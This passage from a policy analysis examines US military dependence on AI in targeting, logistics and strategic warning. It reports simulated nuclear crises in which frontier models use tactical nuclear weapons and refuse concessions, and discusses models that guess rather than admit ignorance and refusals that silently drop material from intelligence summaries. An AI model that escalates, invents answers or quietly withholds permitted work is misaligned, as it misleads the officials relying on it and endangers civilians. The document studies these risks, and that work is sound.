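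CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it reached that figure. Experts cited in RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) put the first day at about twice the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. On that estimate, US forces could manage about half of the day's total long before Maven existed, far more than the tenth CSIS implies. Both figures could be right if CSIS means targets that staff find and process during the fighting, since planners spent months preparing the 2003 list. But planners had also prepared many of the Iranian targets in advance, so the first day is a poor measure of what Maven added.

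In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the best targeting cell of the Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000. The reduction in staff may be smaller in war, because an exercise has no real enemy or civilians.

Named officials have said that the Pentagon used AI heavily, but they have said little about how well it worked. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions. Stanley said that Maven helped strike the 13,000 targets. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. All three run or promote the systems they described. When Agence France-Presse asked about Maven's performance in Iran, the Pentagon and Palantir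 declined to comment.

More specific claims about speed and dependence have weaker support, and no public measurements back them. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. The Washington Post reported that commanders had come to depend so heavily on the system that the government would use its powers to keep it if Amodei ordered the military to stop using it.

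*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, accepts that AI seems to have made the pace possible. AI performs or assists particular tasks, such as tracking objects or estimating civilian harm, and the degree of automation varies by task. RUSI rejects the popular picture of an algorithm that turns raw data into an approved target. It also finds it unclear how closely humans oversaw those tasks in Iran, and Cooper's assurance does not settle that question.

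### How much time people had to review

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If one person spends 30 minutes reviewing each target, the work takes 500 hours a day, which requires about 21 reviewers at any given time, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. At 400 targets a day, eight or nine reviewers at a time would be enough.

A large military can find 63 analysts, but the software that speeds up targeting is also meant to reduce the number of staff. A cell of 20 people working 12-hour shifts has 240 working hours a day, or just over 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets if they do nothing else.

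The 30 minutes is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on the kind of target. Analysts can review fixed sites before the war, and 500 hours of review spread over the preceding month would occupy about two people full-time. If checking each site properly took a whole working day, the same list would occupy 33 people, still a modest number for a major war. The speed of the first day therefore does not by itself explain a missed check on a planned target. Commanders decide beforehand how many people to assign and whether someone has to look again shortly before the strike. They have less choice with targets that appear during the fighting, because a launcher may drive away before an analyst finishes the review.

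Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026) for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that operators' windows for reviewing intelligence were "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow, though he did not say how long the windows were. David Leslie, an ethics professor who has watched demonstrations of military AI, warned that people can feel detached from a decision when a machine has done the thinking for them.

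The Pentagon had also cut the staff who carried out its strategy for reducing civilian harm. These specialists, who worked inside the regional commands, were to map where civilians were before an attack and investigate afterward. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90 percent of that effort is gone. Neither a faster map nor a language model automatically replaces the specialists' work. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, said that militaries don't get features that prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them.

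A commander can approve a strike and still depend on AI to detect the target. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, describes the strike. It also finds no evidence that early Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after the military introduced the system. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified, so it is unclear whether Maven caused the increase.

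These problems fall outside the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to help with targeting as long as a person approved each strike, however quickly. Neither keeping Anthropic's exclusion nor adopting an "any lawful use" term would have changed how long any review in Iran took.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Iranian state media first reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, but in April the county prosecutor gave a final total of 156. News outlets usually call it a girls' school, but boys studied on the ground floor, and the prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead.

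The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war.

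An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

Their accounts agree that the intelligence was outdated. US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that nobody planning the strike saw the note because the relevant systems were not connected. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck the outdated intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency" (reported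 in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). The two accounts are compatible, since a planner could dismiss a general warning that a file is old without seeing the note that explains what has changed.

The sources disagree more about AI's role in the strike. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had any role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. RUSI also calls the strike a human error, although it thinks AI tools were "almost certainly" involved at some stage of its preparation. O'Connor, by contrast, writes that officials cited in several news reports listed over-reliance on AI among the causes.

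An out-of-date database and an ignored warning are enough to explain the strike without any mistake by Claude or by computer vision. AI could still have contributed indirectly if staff assumed that targets in Maven had already passed every check, or if the pace that Maven allowed discouraged them from stopping. The published evidence does not establish either. The investigation's findings reached Central Command in April, an official said in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. But in July, leaders had still not ordered the standard intelligence review that would help explain what went wrong, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

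The military responded by giving software a larger role in checking targets. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases. These changes might have caught the error in Minab. They also make commanders more dependent on Maven, because losing it would now mean losing a safeguard as well as a faster way to strike.

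### If the system or the model were withdrawn

CSIS's description of the components suggests how losing Claude overnight would differ from losing all of Maven for a commander who is three weeks into the campaign and striking 400 targets a day.

| Task | Without the language model | Without Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing data together | Continues on one map | Staff return to separate systems |
| Finding objects in images | Continues | Detections may continue elsewhere, but staff must transfer them by hand |
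| Reading documents and finding patterns | Analysts do it themselves, more slowly | The same, with the material scattered |
| Matching targets to weapons | Continues | Staff compare the options by hand |
| Ordering a strike and watching the result | Continues | Staff use other systems |

Losing Maven would be much worse. A staff sized for the software would have to work without it, and the commander could not quickly recruit the hundreds or thousands of trained people that the older methods needed. Aircraft, missiles and target lists would remain, so strikes on known sites could continue for some time. Attacks on moving targets would suffer most, since they depend on connecting a detection to a weapon within minutes.

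The effect of losing Claude alone is harder to estimate. If the anonymous official's figures should be multiplied, computer vision and the language model together make targeting 50 times faster, and losing the model would cut that speed by four-fifths. If the figures should be added, targeting is 15 times faster and the loss would be one-third. Either way, targeting would still be ten times faster than before Maven. In the exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps achieved its hundredfold saving in staff before the companies announced Claude's arrival on classified networks in November 2024, which supports the view that the system can manage without Claude.

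Claude may have become more important since then. People without specialist training could use Maven once it accepted questions in ordinary language, and the number of users doubled during 2026. If the model became unavailable, experienced analysts could go back to searching for themselves, but newer users might struggle. A commander could then accept fewer strikes, or keep up the pace by giving each target less scrutiny, which would put civilians at greater risk. That risk is a reason to plan in advance for a slower pace, and a reason to want assured access even for someone who opposed the war. The Pentagon has named Google, xAI and OpenAI as possible sources of a replacement model.

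Targeting speed also matters less when something else limits the campaign. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, a slower system would have been less of a disadvantage to the United States than the number of strikes suggests, although people could still have died wherever troops needed a quick strike against a launcher about to fire.

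In its spending, the Pentagon has committed to the Maven platform rather than to any one model. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for fiscal year 2027. Amazon Web Services hosts the platform. Mazol wants Congress to fund government-owned data centers run by contractors, which would reduce dependence on commercial hosting but not on Palantir. A guarantee of access from the language model's supplier would not bind Palantir.

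## Dependence in logistics

The armed forces use AI throughout logistics, which covers buying, storing, moving and repairing what a force needs, but few of these uses involve frontier models. Older software still does most of the calculating. Staff mostly use language models to read reports, answer questions and write summaries, so losing a model would currently slow staff work more than the delivery of supplies.

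### Forecasts, routes and repairs

Demand forecasting estimates how many shells or spare parts a unit will use. Route optimization matches cargo to ships, aircraft and roads, and predictive maintenance uses repair records and sensor data to estimate when a part will fail. None of these tasks requires a frontier model. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the whole military, had a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool decades before ChatGPT. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning* credits it with cutting the time needed to plan a deployment from four days to hours.

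The Defense Logistics Agency, which manages nine supply chains for the armed forces, looked at tools such as ChatGPT and decided that its main mission needed something more accurate, according to GovCIO Media's *AI's Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics*. Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) reports that the agency had over 55 models in production, testing or use for tasks such as demand planning, and handled about 10,000 automated contract orders a day. Adarryl Roberts, its chief information officer, said it had concentrated on "deterministic models", which give the same output whenever they receive the same input. That is a sensible choice for an agency that places thousands of orders a day, because staff can trace a bad order to the rule or figure that caused it, which is much harder with a language model.

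The military services use AI tools for logistics. The Army's sustainment command in the Pacific uses AI to analyze demand when deciding which supplies to store near likely fighting, because it cannot store everything there, its commander said in Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026). Boeing (2025) described machine-learning tools that help plan how to load military cargo, and said the government had picked eight of the tools' nine experimental functions for full development.

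The Defense Logistics Agency's preference for predictable software may be weakening. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that the agency had nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously by September 2026. Some of these bots may not run on a language model, though, because officials and companies use "agentic" loosely.

### Where language models have come in

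The best-documented case comes from the war on Iran. Transportation Command moved its data scientists into its operations center, beside the officers running the operation, and gave them 24 hours to build a working prototype for each problem. They built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, all inside the Maven Smart System, according to Vincent (2026), *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*.

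One of these tools read the many incoming State Department cables and summarized those that affected the command, such as those about restrictions on bases and overflight. The team then gave it the command's data on aircraft and cargo. Each morning the commander, General Randall Reed, could ask what had happened in the past 24 hours and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. The tool probably ran on Claude, which was the language model in Maven during the war. Many of the other apps may have been ordinary dashboards.

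Other projects combine a language model with conventional planning software. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a planning tool for the commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it combines Scale's AI agents, Microsoft's language models and a software platform from Anduril. The Marines are testing Manifest, a "decision engine" that connects maintenance and inventory records with data on more than 4 million vendors. Planners can query it in plain language through an interface called Argus, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026).

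The Intercept found that logistics was among the aims of the prototypes under the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with the four suppliers, but the contract language it published names no logistics task. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract allows the company's engineers to work inside combatant commands, of which Transportation Command is one. In the Iran war, that command's own analysts built the apps. If a supplier's engineers did this work, the command would depend on the supplier for people as well as for a model.

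Some of the reading in military logistics may not need a commercial supplier. Lincoln Laboratory, a research center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed language tools for the Air Force center that directs about a thousand transport aircraft. The tools summarize and search the hundreds of chat messages that crews and controllers exchange each day. The laboratory's *Artificial intelligence enhances air mobility planning* gives the example of an alert that crew members lack visas for Congo, which could delay a flight. A separate tool, still in development, predicts how long an aircraft will need to unload.

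### Rerouting supplies after a port closes

If a missile closed the port where 900 containers of ammunition were due, the containers would have to be rerouted. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* describes this kind of rerouting as something AI could do. With current technology, the work would divide roughly as follows.

1. The language model reads damage reports, cables and messages. It lists the affected shipments, the ports that are still open and the countries that will allow the cargo through.
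2. It collects the units' supply reports, which give stocks, rates of use and expected needs for the next one to three days. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A model can point out a missing figure but cannot know what it should be.
3. It passes the figures to an optimizer, a program that searches for the best plan within fixed limits.
4. It turns the result into a few options in plain English, and drafts the orders.
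5. An officer checks the options and chooses one.

The optimizer does the arithmetic. Say port B adds one day of sailing and can unload 100 containers a day, while port C adds three days and can unload 300. Sending everything to B takes 10 days, and sending everything to C takes 6. To find the best split, the optimizer looks for the time T at which both ports finish together:

100(T − 1) + 300(T − 3) = 900

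T is 4.75 days, with 375 containers going to B and 525 to C. A real problem works the same way but has thousands of such limits, including the size of each ship, the number of trucks and the danger on each road.

If a damaged crane means that port C can unload only 30 containers a day, and the language model reads this as 300, the optimizer will still recommend the same split, and the last container will come ashore after 20.5 days. With the correct figure, the optimizer would have sent most of the cargo to port B and finished in about 8.4 days. An officer who sees only the summary could easily miss the mistake, so someone needs to compare the important figures with the original reports. Reed worries that an adversary could cause such errors on purpose. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), he warned of enemies manipulating algorithms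 until logisticians make "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence".

If the language model became unavailable, the optimizer, databases and ships would remain, but staff would have to read the reports, type in the figures and write the orders themselves. For one port, this might take a few hours. During a large war, with several ports damaged and hundreds of units reporting, reading the reports could take so long that the plan would be out of date before staff finished it.

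Much of the military still works by hand. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follow the resupply of ammunition to Army artillery. Staff coordinate by voice, email and chat, and keep the information in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven into an integrated system with routing tools like those of FedEx or UPS, but this system does not exist yet. They see access to data as the main obstacle, since individual units hold much of it in files that no other system can read. A better language model would not solve that problem, and until a force solves it, the force cannot depend on a model for the whole task.

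### Savings, and the limits of government platforms

The reported savings come from very different tools.

| Tool | How it works | Reported saving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bots" at one branch of the Defense Logistics Agency | Fixed rules | About 18,000 staff hours across 20 uses | Skelton (2026), in *Bot boost* |
| Manifest, for Marine medical supplies | Decision engine with a conversational interface | 25 percent lower purchasing costs and 30 percent less materiel handled | The maker, Tagup, in Defense One |
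| Transportation Command's morning summary | Probably a language model | 15 seconds, instead of hours of work by four or five people | Vincent |

Every figure comes from the organization that runs or sells the tool, and none includes the time people spend correcting errors. The largest saving in staff time, equal to about nine people working for a year, came from rule-based software that no frontier model supplier can withdraw. The morning summary saved less time. If "hours" meant three hours, the summary replaced 12 to 15 hours of work a day, or roughly two full-time jobs. Its greater value may be that a commander can ask a follow-up question and get the answer before the meeting ends.

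Officials who use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform for commercial models, describe a less advanced situation. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API (the connection through which other software can call a model), could not work inside an email inbox and did not let users build agents. The last complaint may not apply to everyone, because the Pentagon was training sailors to build agents on the platform in July. The time comparison is also one anonymous official's estimate, and it concerns office work in general. Still, a model that cannot reach the supply databases cannot reroute a shipment, and a unit that uses it only to edit memos would lose little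 if it became unavailable.

### Lost skills and rebuilt routines

Roberts said in the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026) that AI "is not going to be doing anything that we're already not doing". People should therefore be able to take the work back, but only while somebody remembers how to do it and the old way of working still exists.

Skills fade first in the tasks that a model does best. The four or five people who used to assemble Reed's morning report knew which database was usually late and which unit's numbers to doubt. Officers change posts every few years, so their successors may never learn this. Using the model first can also become a rule. Another official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wants them to learn to use AI, but they may get less practice at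 doing the work without it.

Routines are harder to reverse once they have been rebuilt around AI. In July the Defense Logistics Agency opened a transformation center to redesign its processes around AI over 18 months. According to *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026), the center will first remove steps from complex processes and then reduce the number of processes. Staff can already find any item in any warehouse, but they have to open several systems to do it. The center wants to put everything on one screen, possibly with AI agents in the background to flag problems. This would make searching easier, but staff can't go back to the old screens once the agency retires them. If the agents then stop flagging problems, staff will no longer be in the habit of looking for them.

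The military is also becoming more dependent on Palantir as the company's Maven system replaces other data analysis systems. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of them, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

Automation can also preserve knowledge of how a job is done. Defense Logistics Agency staff interview the people who do the job and map each step before they write a bot, then test it under many conditions. The resulting documents could serve as a manual if the software failed. A team that builds an app in 24 hours during a war is less likely to produce such documents.

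So far the evidence shows changing routines more clearly than lost skills. Goulait reports employees' fears about their roles, not a failure during an outage. A command could test how much it depends on the model by switching it off for a day during an exercise and measuring how late the plans are. This test would be useful even if suppliers never cut off access, because adversaries can attack connections to disable AI tools, as Roberts pointed out in Mahoney (2026), *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*. Reed hopes that AI will randomize supply routes while the enemy is disrupting communications, but a model in a distant data center may be unreachable then. No contract with a supplier can prevent this, so units near the fighting need either a local copy of the model or people who can do the work by hand.

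### Continuity or an override right

Logistics gives the Pentagon little reason to demand an override right. Neither of Anthropic's two exclusions covered the movement of supplies. A model might refuse to help plan an ammunition delivery because its training leads it to avoid requests that involve explosives. But the supplier doesn't object to that task, and the two sides can fix the problem in a government version such as Claude Gov.

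The case for guaranteed continuity is stronger, and it will grow as the agencies rebuild their routines. A shutdown in the first days of a war would come when cables and requests were arriving fastest. Given a few weeks, staff could move to another model or organize the work by hand. Logistics therefore needs a long notice period, a second model that has already passed its tests, and a fallback that people have practiced. The removal of Claude partly supports this. Michael said in September that Maven had moved to other suppliers' models months earlier, and some of Transportation Command's wartime prototypes were still in use in November. If those prototypes included the tools built on Claude, the tools survived the loss of their original model without any override.

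A supporter of override could reply that logistics is not separate from fighting, since the same model in Maven may serve both the officer choosing targets and the officer sending shells. A supplier that objected to a particular war could forbid the use of its model in any part of it, including the supply ships. This risk is real, but a promise narrower than override would address it. The supplier could agree not to withdraw the model or add restrictions until the contract ends and the customer has had time to switch. The Pentagon would keep the logistics uses it had at signing, and the supplier could keep its exclusions for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

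## Dependence in strategic warning

Strategic warning is intelligence that an adversary is preparing an attack or another major hostile act, given in time to respond. Much of the work is reading, which language models do quickly. But attacks are rare, so even if a system raises false alarms in very few quiet weeks, most of its alarms can still be false.

### How warning analysis works

Suppose an intelligence office watches one country's army for signs that it will invade a neighbor. Its analysts begin with a list of indicators, the things an army has to do before it attacks, such as moving fuel forward, setting up field hospitals and canceling leave. For each indicator they work out a baseline, the normal level for the time of year, because an army that exercises every September also moves fuel then. They then set a threshold, the departure from the baseline that calls for a closer look.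 When enough indicators cross their thresholds, an analyst writes a report telling leaders what has changed, what might explain it and how likely an attack is.

Ordinary intelligence analysis looks for the most likely explanation, which for a troop movement is usually an exercise. A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2024) contrasts this habit with warning analysis, which requires the analyst to keep asking what else the movement could be. It also describes a separate task, presenting the warning persuasively to the officials who can act on it. Good intelligence often fails at this stage. *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, written by a former US intelligence officer for The Cipher Brief, argues that no single office has the authority to turn a warning into preventive action, a problem that a better AI model would not solve.

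A language model can help with most of the earlier steps. It can translate intercepted messages and local news, sort reports by indicator, flag departures from the baseline and draft the assessment. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* proposes that US agencies pay more attention to leaders' statements as signs of intent, and a model could help by reading every speech a foreign leader gives. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* suggests that the model process the raw data and update the forecasts, while analysts choose the questions, examine the sources for bias and decide how much weight to give each kind of event.

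USI of India's *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of open-source intelligence, lists "adversarial gaming" among the risks. An adversary who guesses what the model looks for could stage false preparations every few weeks until analysts stop paying attention.

### What intelligence agencies have disclosed

Officials have said much more about their enthusiasm for AI than about how they use it. In mid-2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for "a risk-free approach to emerging tech" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In September, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) described changes at the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency to speed up adoption. The most specific account of the CIA's work is secondhand. Keenan writes on a Times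 of Israel blog that the agency has run hundreds of AI projects, including translation and prototype assessments, and has produced at least one intelligence report with AI assistance.

By 2023, British agencies were thinking about the last step in warning, the report to leaders. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) to study how to present intelligence derived from AI without losing rigor or transparency. A US Air Force intelligence unit has since asked the more basic question of how to verify that a model's summary is objective and traceable to its sources, which Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists as a research topic.

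The public record contains little information that would show dependence. It does not show which model, if any, processes warning reports, how many alarms it raises or how often they are wrong. Agencies should be collecting some of this information because, according to Lawfare, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires each intelligence agency to track how effective and safe its AI is. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* adds that this includes documenting limitations and continuing to test the systems.

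### Why most alarms would be false

The numbers in this example are invented. An office watches 20 borders and treats each week on each border as one case, which makes 1,040 cases a year. One case in 1,000 involves real attack preparations. The office's AI system catches 95 percent of these cases and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the rest.

In a typical year the office faces about one real attack preparation, which the system will probably catch. It also gets about 21 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is right is:

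(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 4.5 percent

Such an alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of an attack from 0.1 percent to 4.5 percent. That may justify moving a satellite for a closer look, but it hardly justifies mobilizing an army.

The table shows what would improve the system, using 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real.

| Arrangement | Real cases caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
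|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| One system that misses nothing | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| One system with a tenth of the false alarms | 95 | 200 | 32% |
| Two independent systems that both raise an alarm | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Two systems, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Two systems that always give the same answer | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

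Cutting false alarms greatly increases how far leaders can trust an alarm, while catching the last few attacks barely affects it. Requiring a second independent system to confirm each alarm helps most, although the office then misses about 10 percent of real attacks instead of 5 percent, because both systems have to detect them.

This gain assumes that, in a quiet week, a false alarm from one system does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. A second system built on the same model would probably misread the same exercise in the same way, so its agreement might add almost nothing. Different models can also fail together if they read the same forged message. The best second opinion therefore comes from a different model using different evidence, such as satellite images to check a conclusion drawn from intercepted messages.

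### How often models guess

A model that invents an answer when it does not know one will add to the false alarms or hide a real signal behind a plausible explanation. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this tendency with factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including those in which the model admitted it did not know.

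The rate of guessing differs widely among the leading models. In November the firm put it at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, and in late October at 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the same setting. The rate was only 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It was also 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, but 11 percent at high effort in October, so an agency needs to test the exact configuration it will use.

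Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 percent, but it was not the model that guessed least. Its net score was 67. If the net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, the model was wrong on about 12 percent of all questions and guessed on more than half of those it could not answer correctly. For warning, a less accurate model that reliably indicates when it cannot answer may be the better choice, because a person can then look for the answer.

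Models' knowledge is improving quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best model's net score was slightly above zero, and the current version of the test is harder. But the test measures recall and has no questions on military intelligence. An analyst would normally give the model the reports, which should reduce guessing, though measuring by how much would require a separate test.

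### Simulated crises

Two experiments published in 2026 placed frontier models in simulated nuclear crises. They mainly test which decisions a model makes or recommends, and neither measures whether it can detect attack preparations in a stream of mostly harmless reports.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and random accidents occasionally made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

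Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the setting. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

The models' forecasts of their opponents' moves are the part of Payne's study closest to strategic warning. They were fairly accurate in games without a deadline, but under time pressure the models sometimes noted danger signs and still predicted restraint. In one game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to launch a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Payne also cites a game in which Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and suffered an all-out strike. This is weaker evidence of a forecasting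 failure, because GPT-5.2 had chosen only a "final nuclear warning" and an accident turned it into war, which no forecaster could have predicted from GPT-5.2's intentions.

Twenty-one games is a small sample, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The models were also playing to win with fictional countries.

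*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used real countries and a much larger sample. The researchers, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times by choosing from a fixed list of options, which produced about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its responses and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may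 reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, and it appeared far more ready to use nuclear weapons in one than in the other. The rates are not directly comparable, because a game gave the model many turns to cross the nuclear threshold, but the difference is a reason not to treat either rate as a fixed trait of the model. Jensen and colleagues add that their multiple-choice format left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and that they had no human answers for comparison. The main suppliers have since released newer models.

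The instability still matters for warning because an office that asks a model once and receives a confident answer cannot tell whether a second attempt would produce the same one. Repeating the question reveals inconsistency, but five matching answers could all contain the same mistake. Translation may also change a model's answers. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

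### Nuclear early warning and launch authority

Strategic warning is separate from nuclear early warning, in which satellites and radars detect missiles already in flight, and from launch authority, which in the United States belongs to the president. Strategic warning analysts may have weeks to reach a judgment, while the officers who watch the early-warning sensors have minutes.

US policy is to keep people in control of nuclear use. In May 2026 the Trump administration said that a person would always be "in the loop", both in advising the president on whether to start or stop using nuclear weapons and in carrying out the order, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress said that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions"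 in carrying out the president's decisions. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", which normally states a view without creating an enforceable duty. Liang reported that the Senate committee's draft for 2027 would turn the principle into a prohibition on AI in launch decisions, but that draft is not law.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA, interprets the section in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people authorize any launch. The Arms Control Association notes that nuclear-armed states have no agreed limits on how AI tools may support nuclear operations. Its *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

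Strategic warning is one reason for that criticism. If a model's assessment has persuaded a president that an adversary is about to attack, the president may read an ambiguous radar signal as confirmation. A person would still make the decision, but would base it partly on a judgment that nobody had checked.

### Whether an override right would help

An override right would do little for most warning work. Neither of Anthropic's exclusions covered foreign intelligence, and refusals seem to be a minor obstacle even on alarming subjects. In Jensen and colleagues' test, the Chinese model GLM had the most refusals and failed answers, which made up less than half a percent of its roughly 47,600 responses.

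A refusal can still do serious damage if nobody notices it. If a model refuses to summarize reports about a nerve agent because its training associates the subject with weapons, an analyst might get a shorter summary with no sign of what is missing. This is a good reason to want a government version that refuses less, and to send every refused report to a person. However, training a model to answer more often might also make it guess more often when it lacks the information, so an agency would have to measure the guessing rate again afterward.

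Assured access matters more, particularly the ability to keep an old version running. Analysts set their thresholds based on how a particular model behaves. If an update doubled the false-alarm rate from 2 to 4 percent, the office with 20 borders would get about 42 false alarms a year, and the chance that an alarm was correct would fall to 2.3 percent. Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days of release is therefore risky for warning unless the old model keeps running while analysts test the new one.

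Buying from several suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs, and 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, because nearly every response advised against it. Models from different suppliers can give nearly the same advice on one subject but differ widely on another.

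An agency can check for shared mistakes by running two systems on a year of quiet weeks. If each has a 2 percent false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, they should raise the same false alarm less than once in 1,040 cases. If they do so ten times in that many cases, the second system adds much less than the agency might expect from a separate supplier's system.

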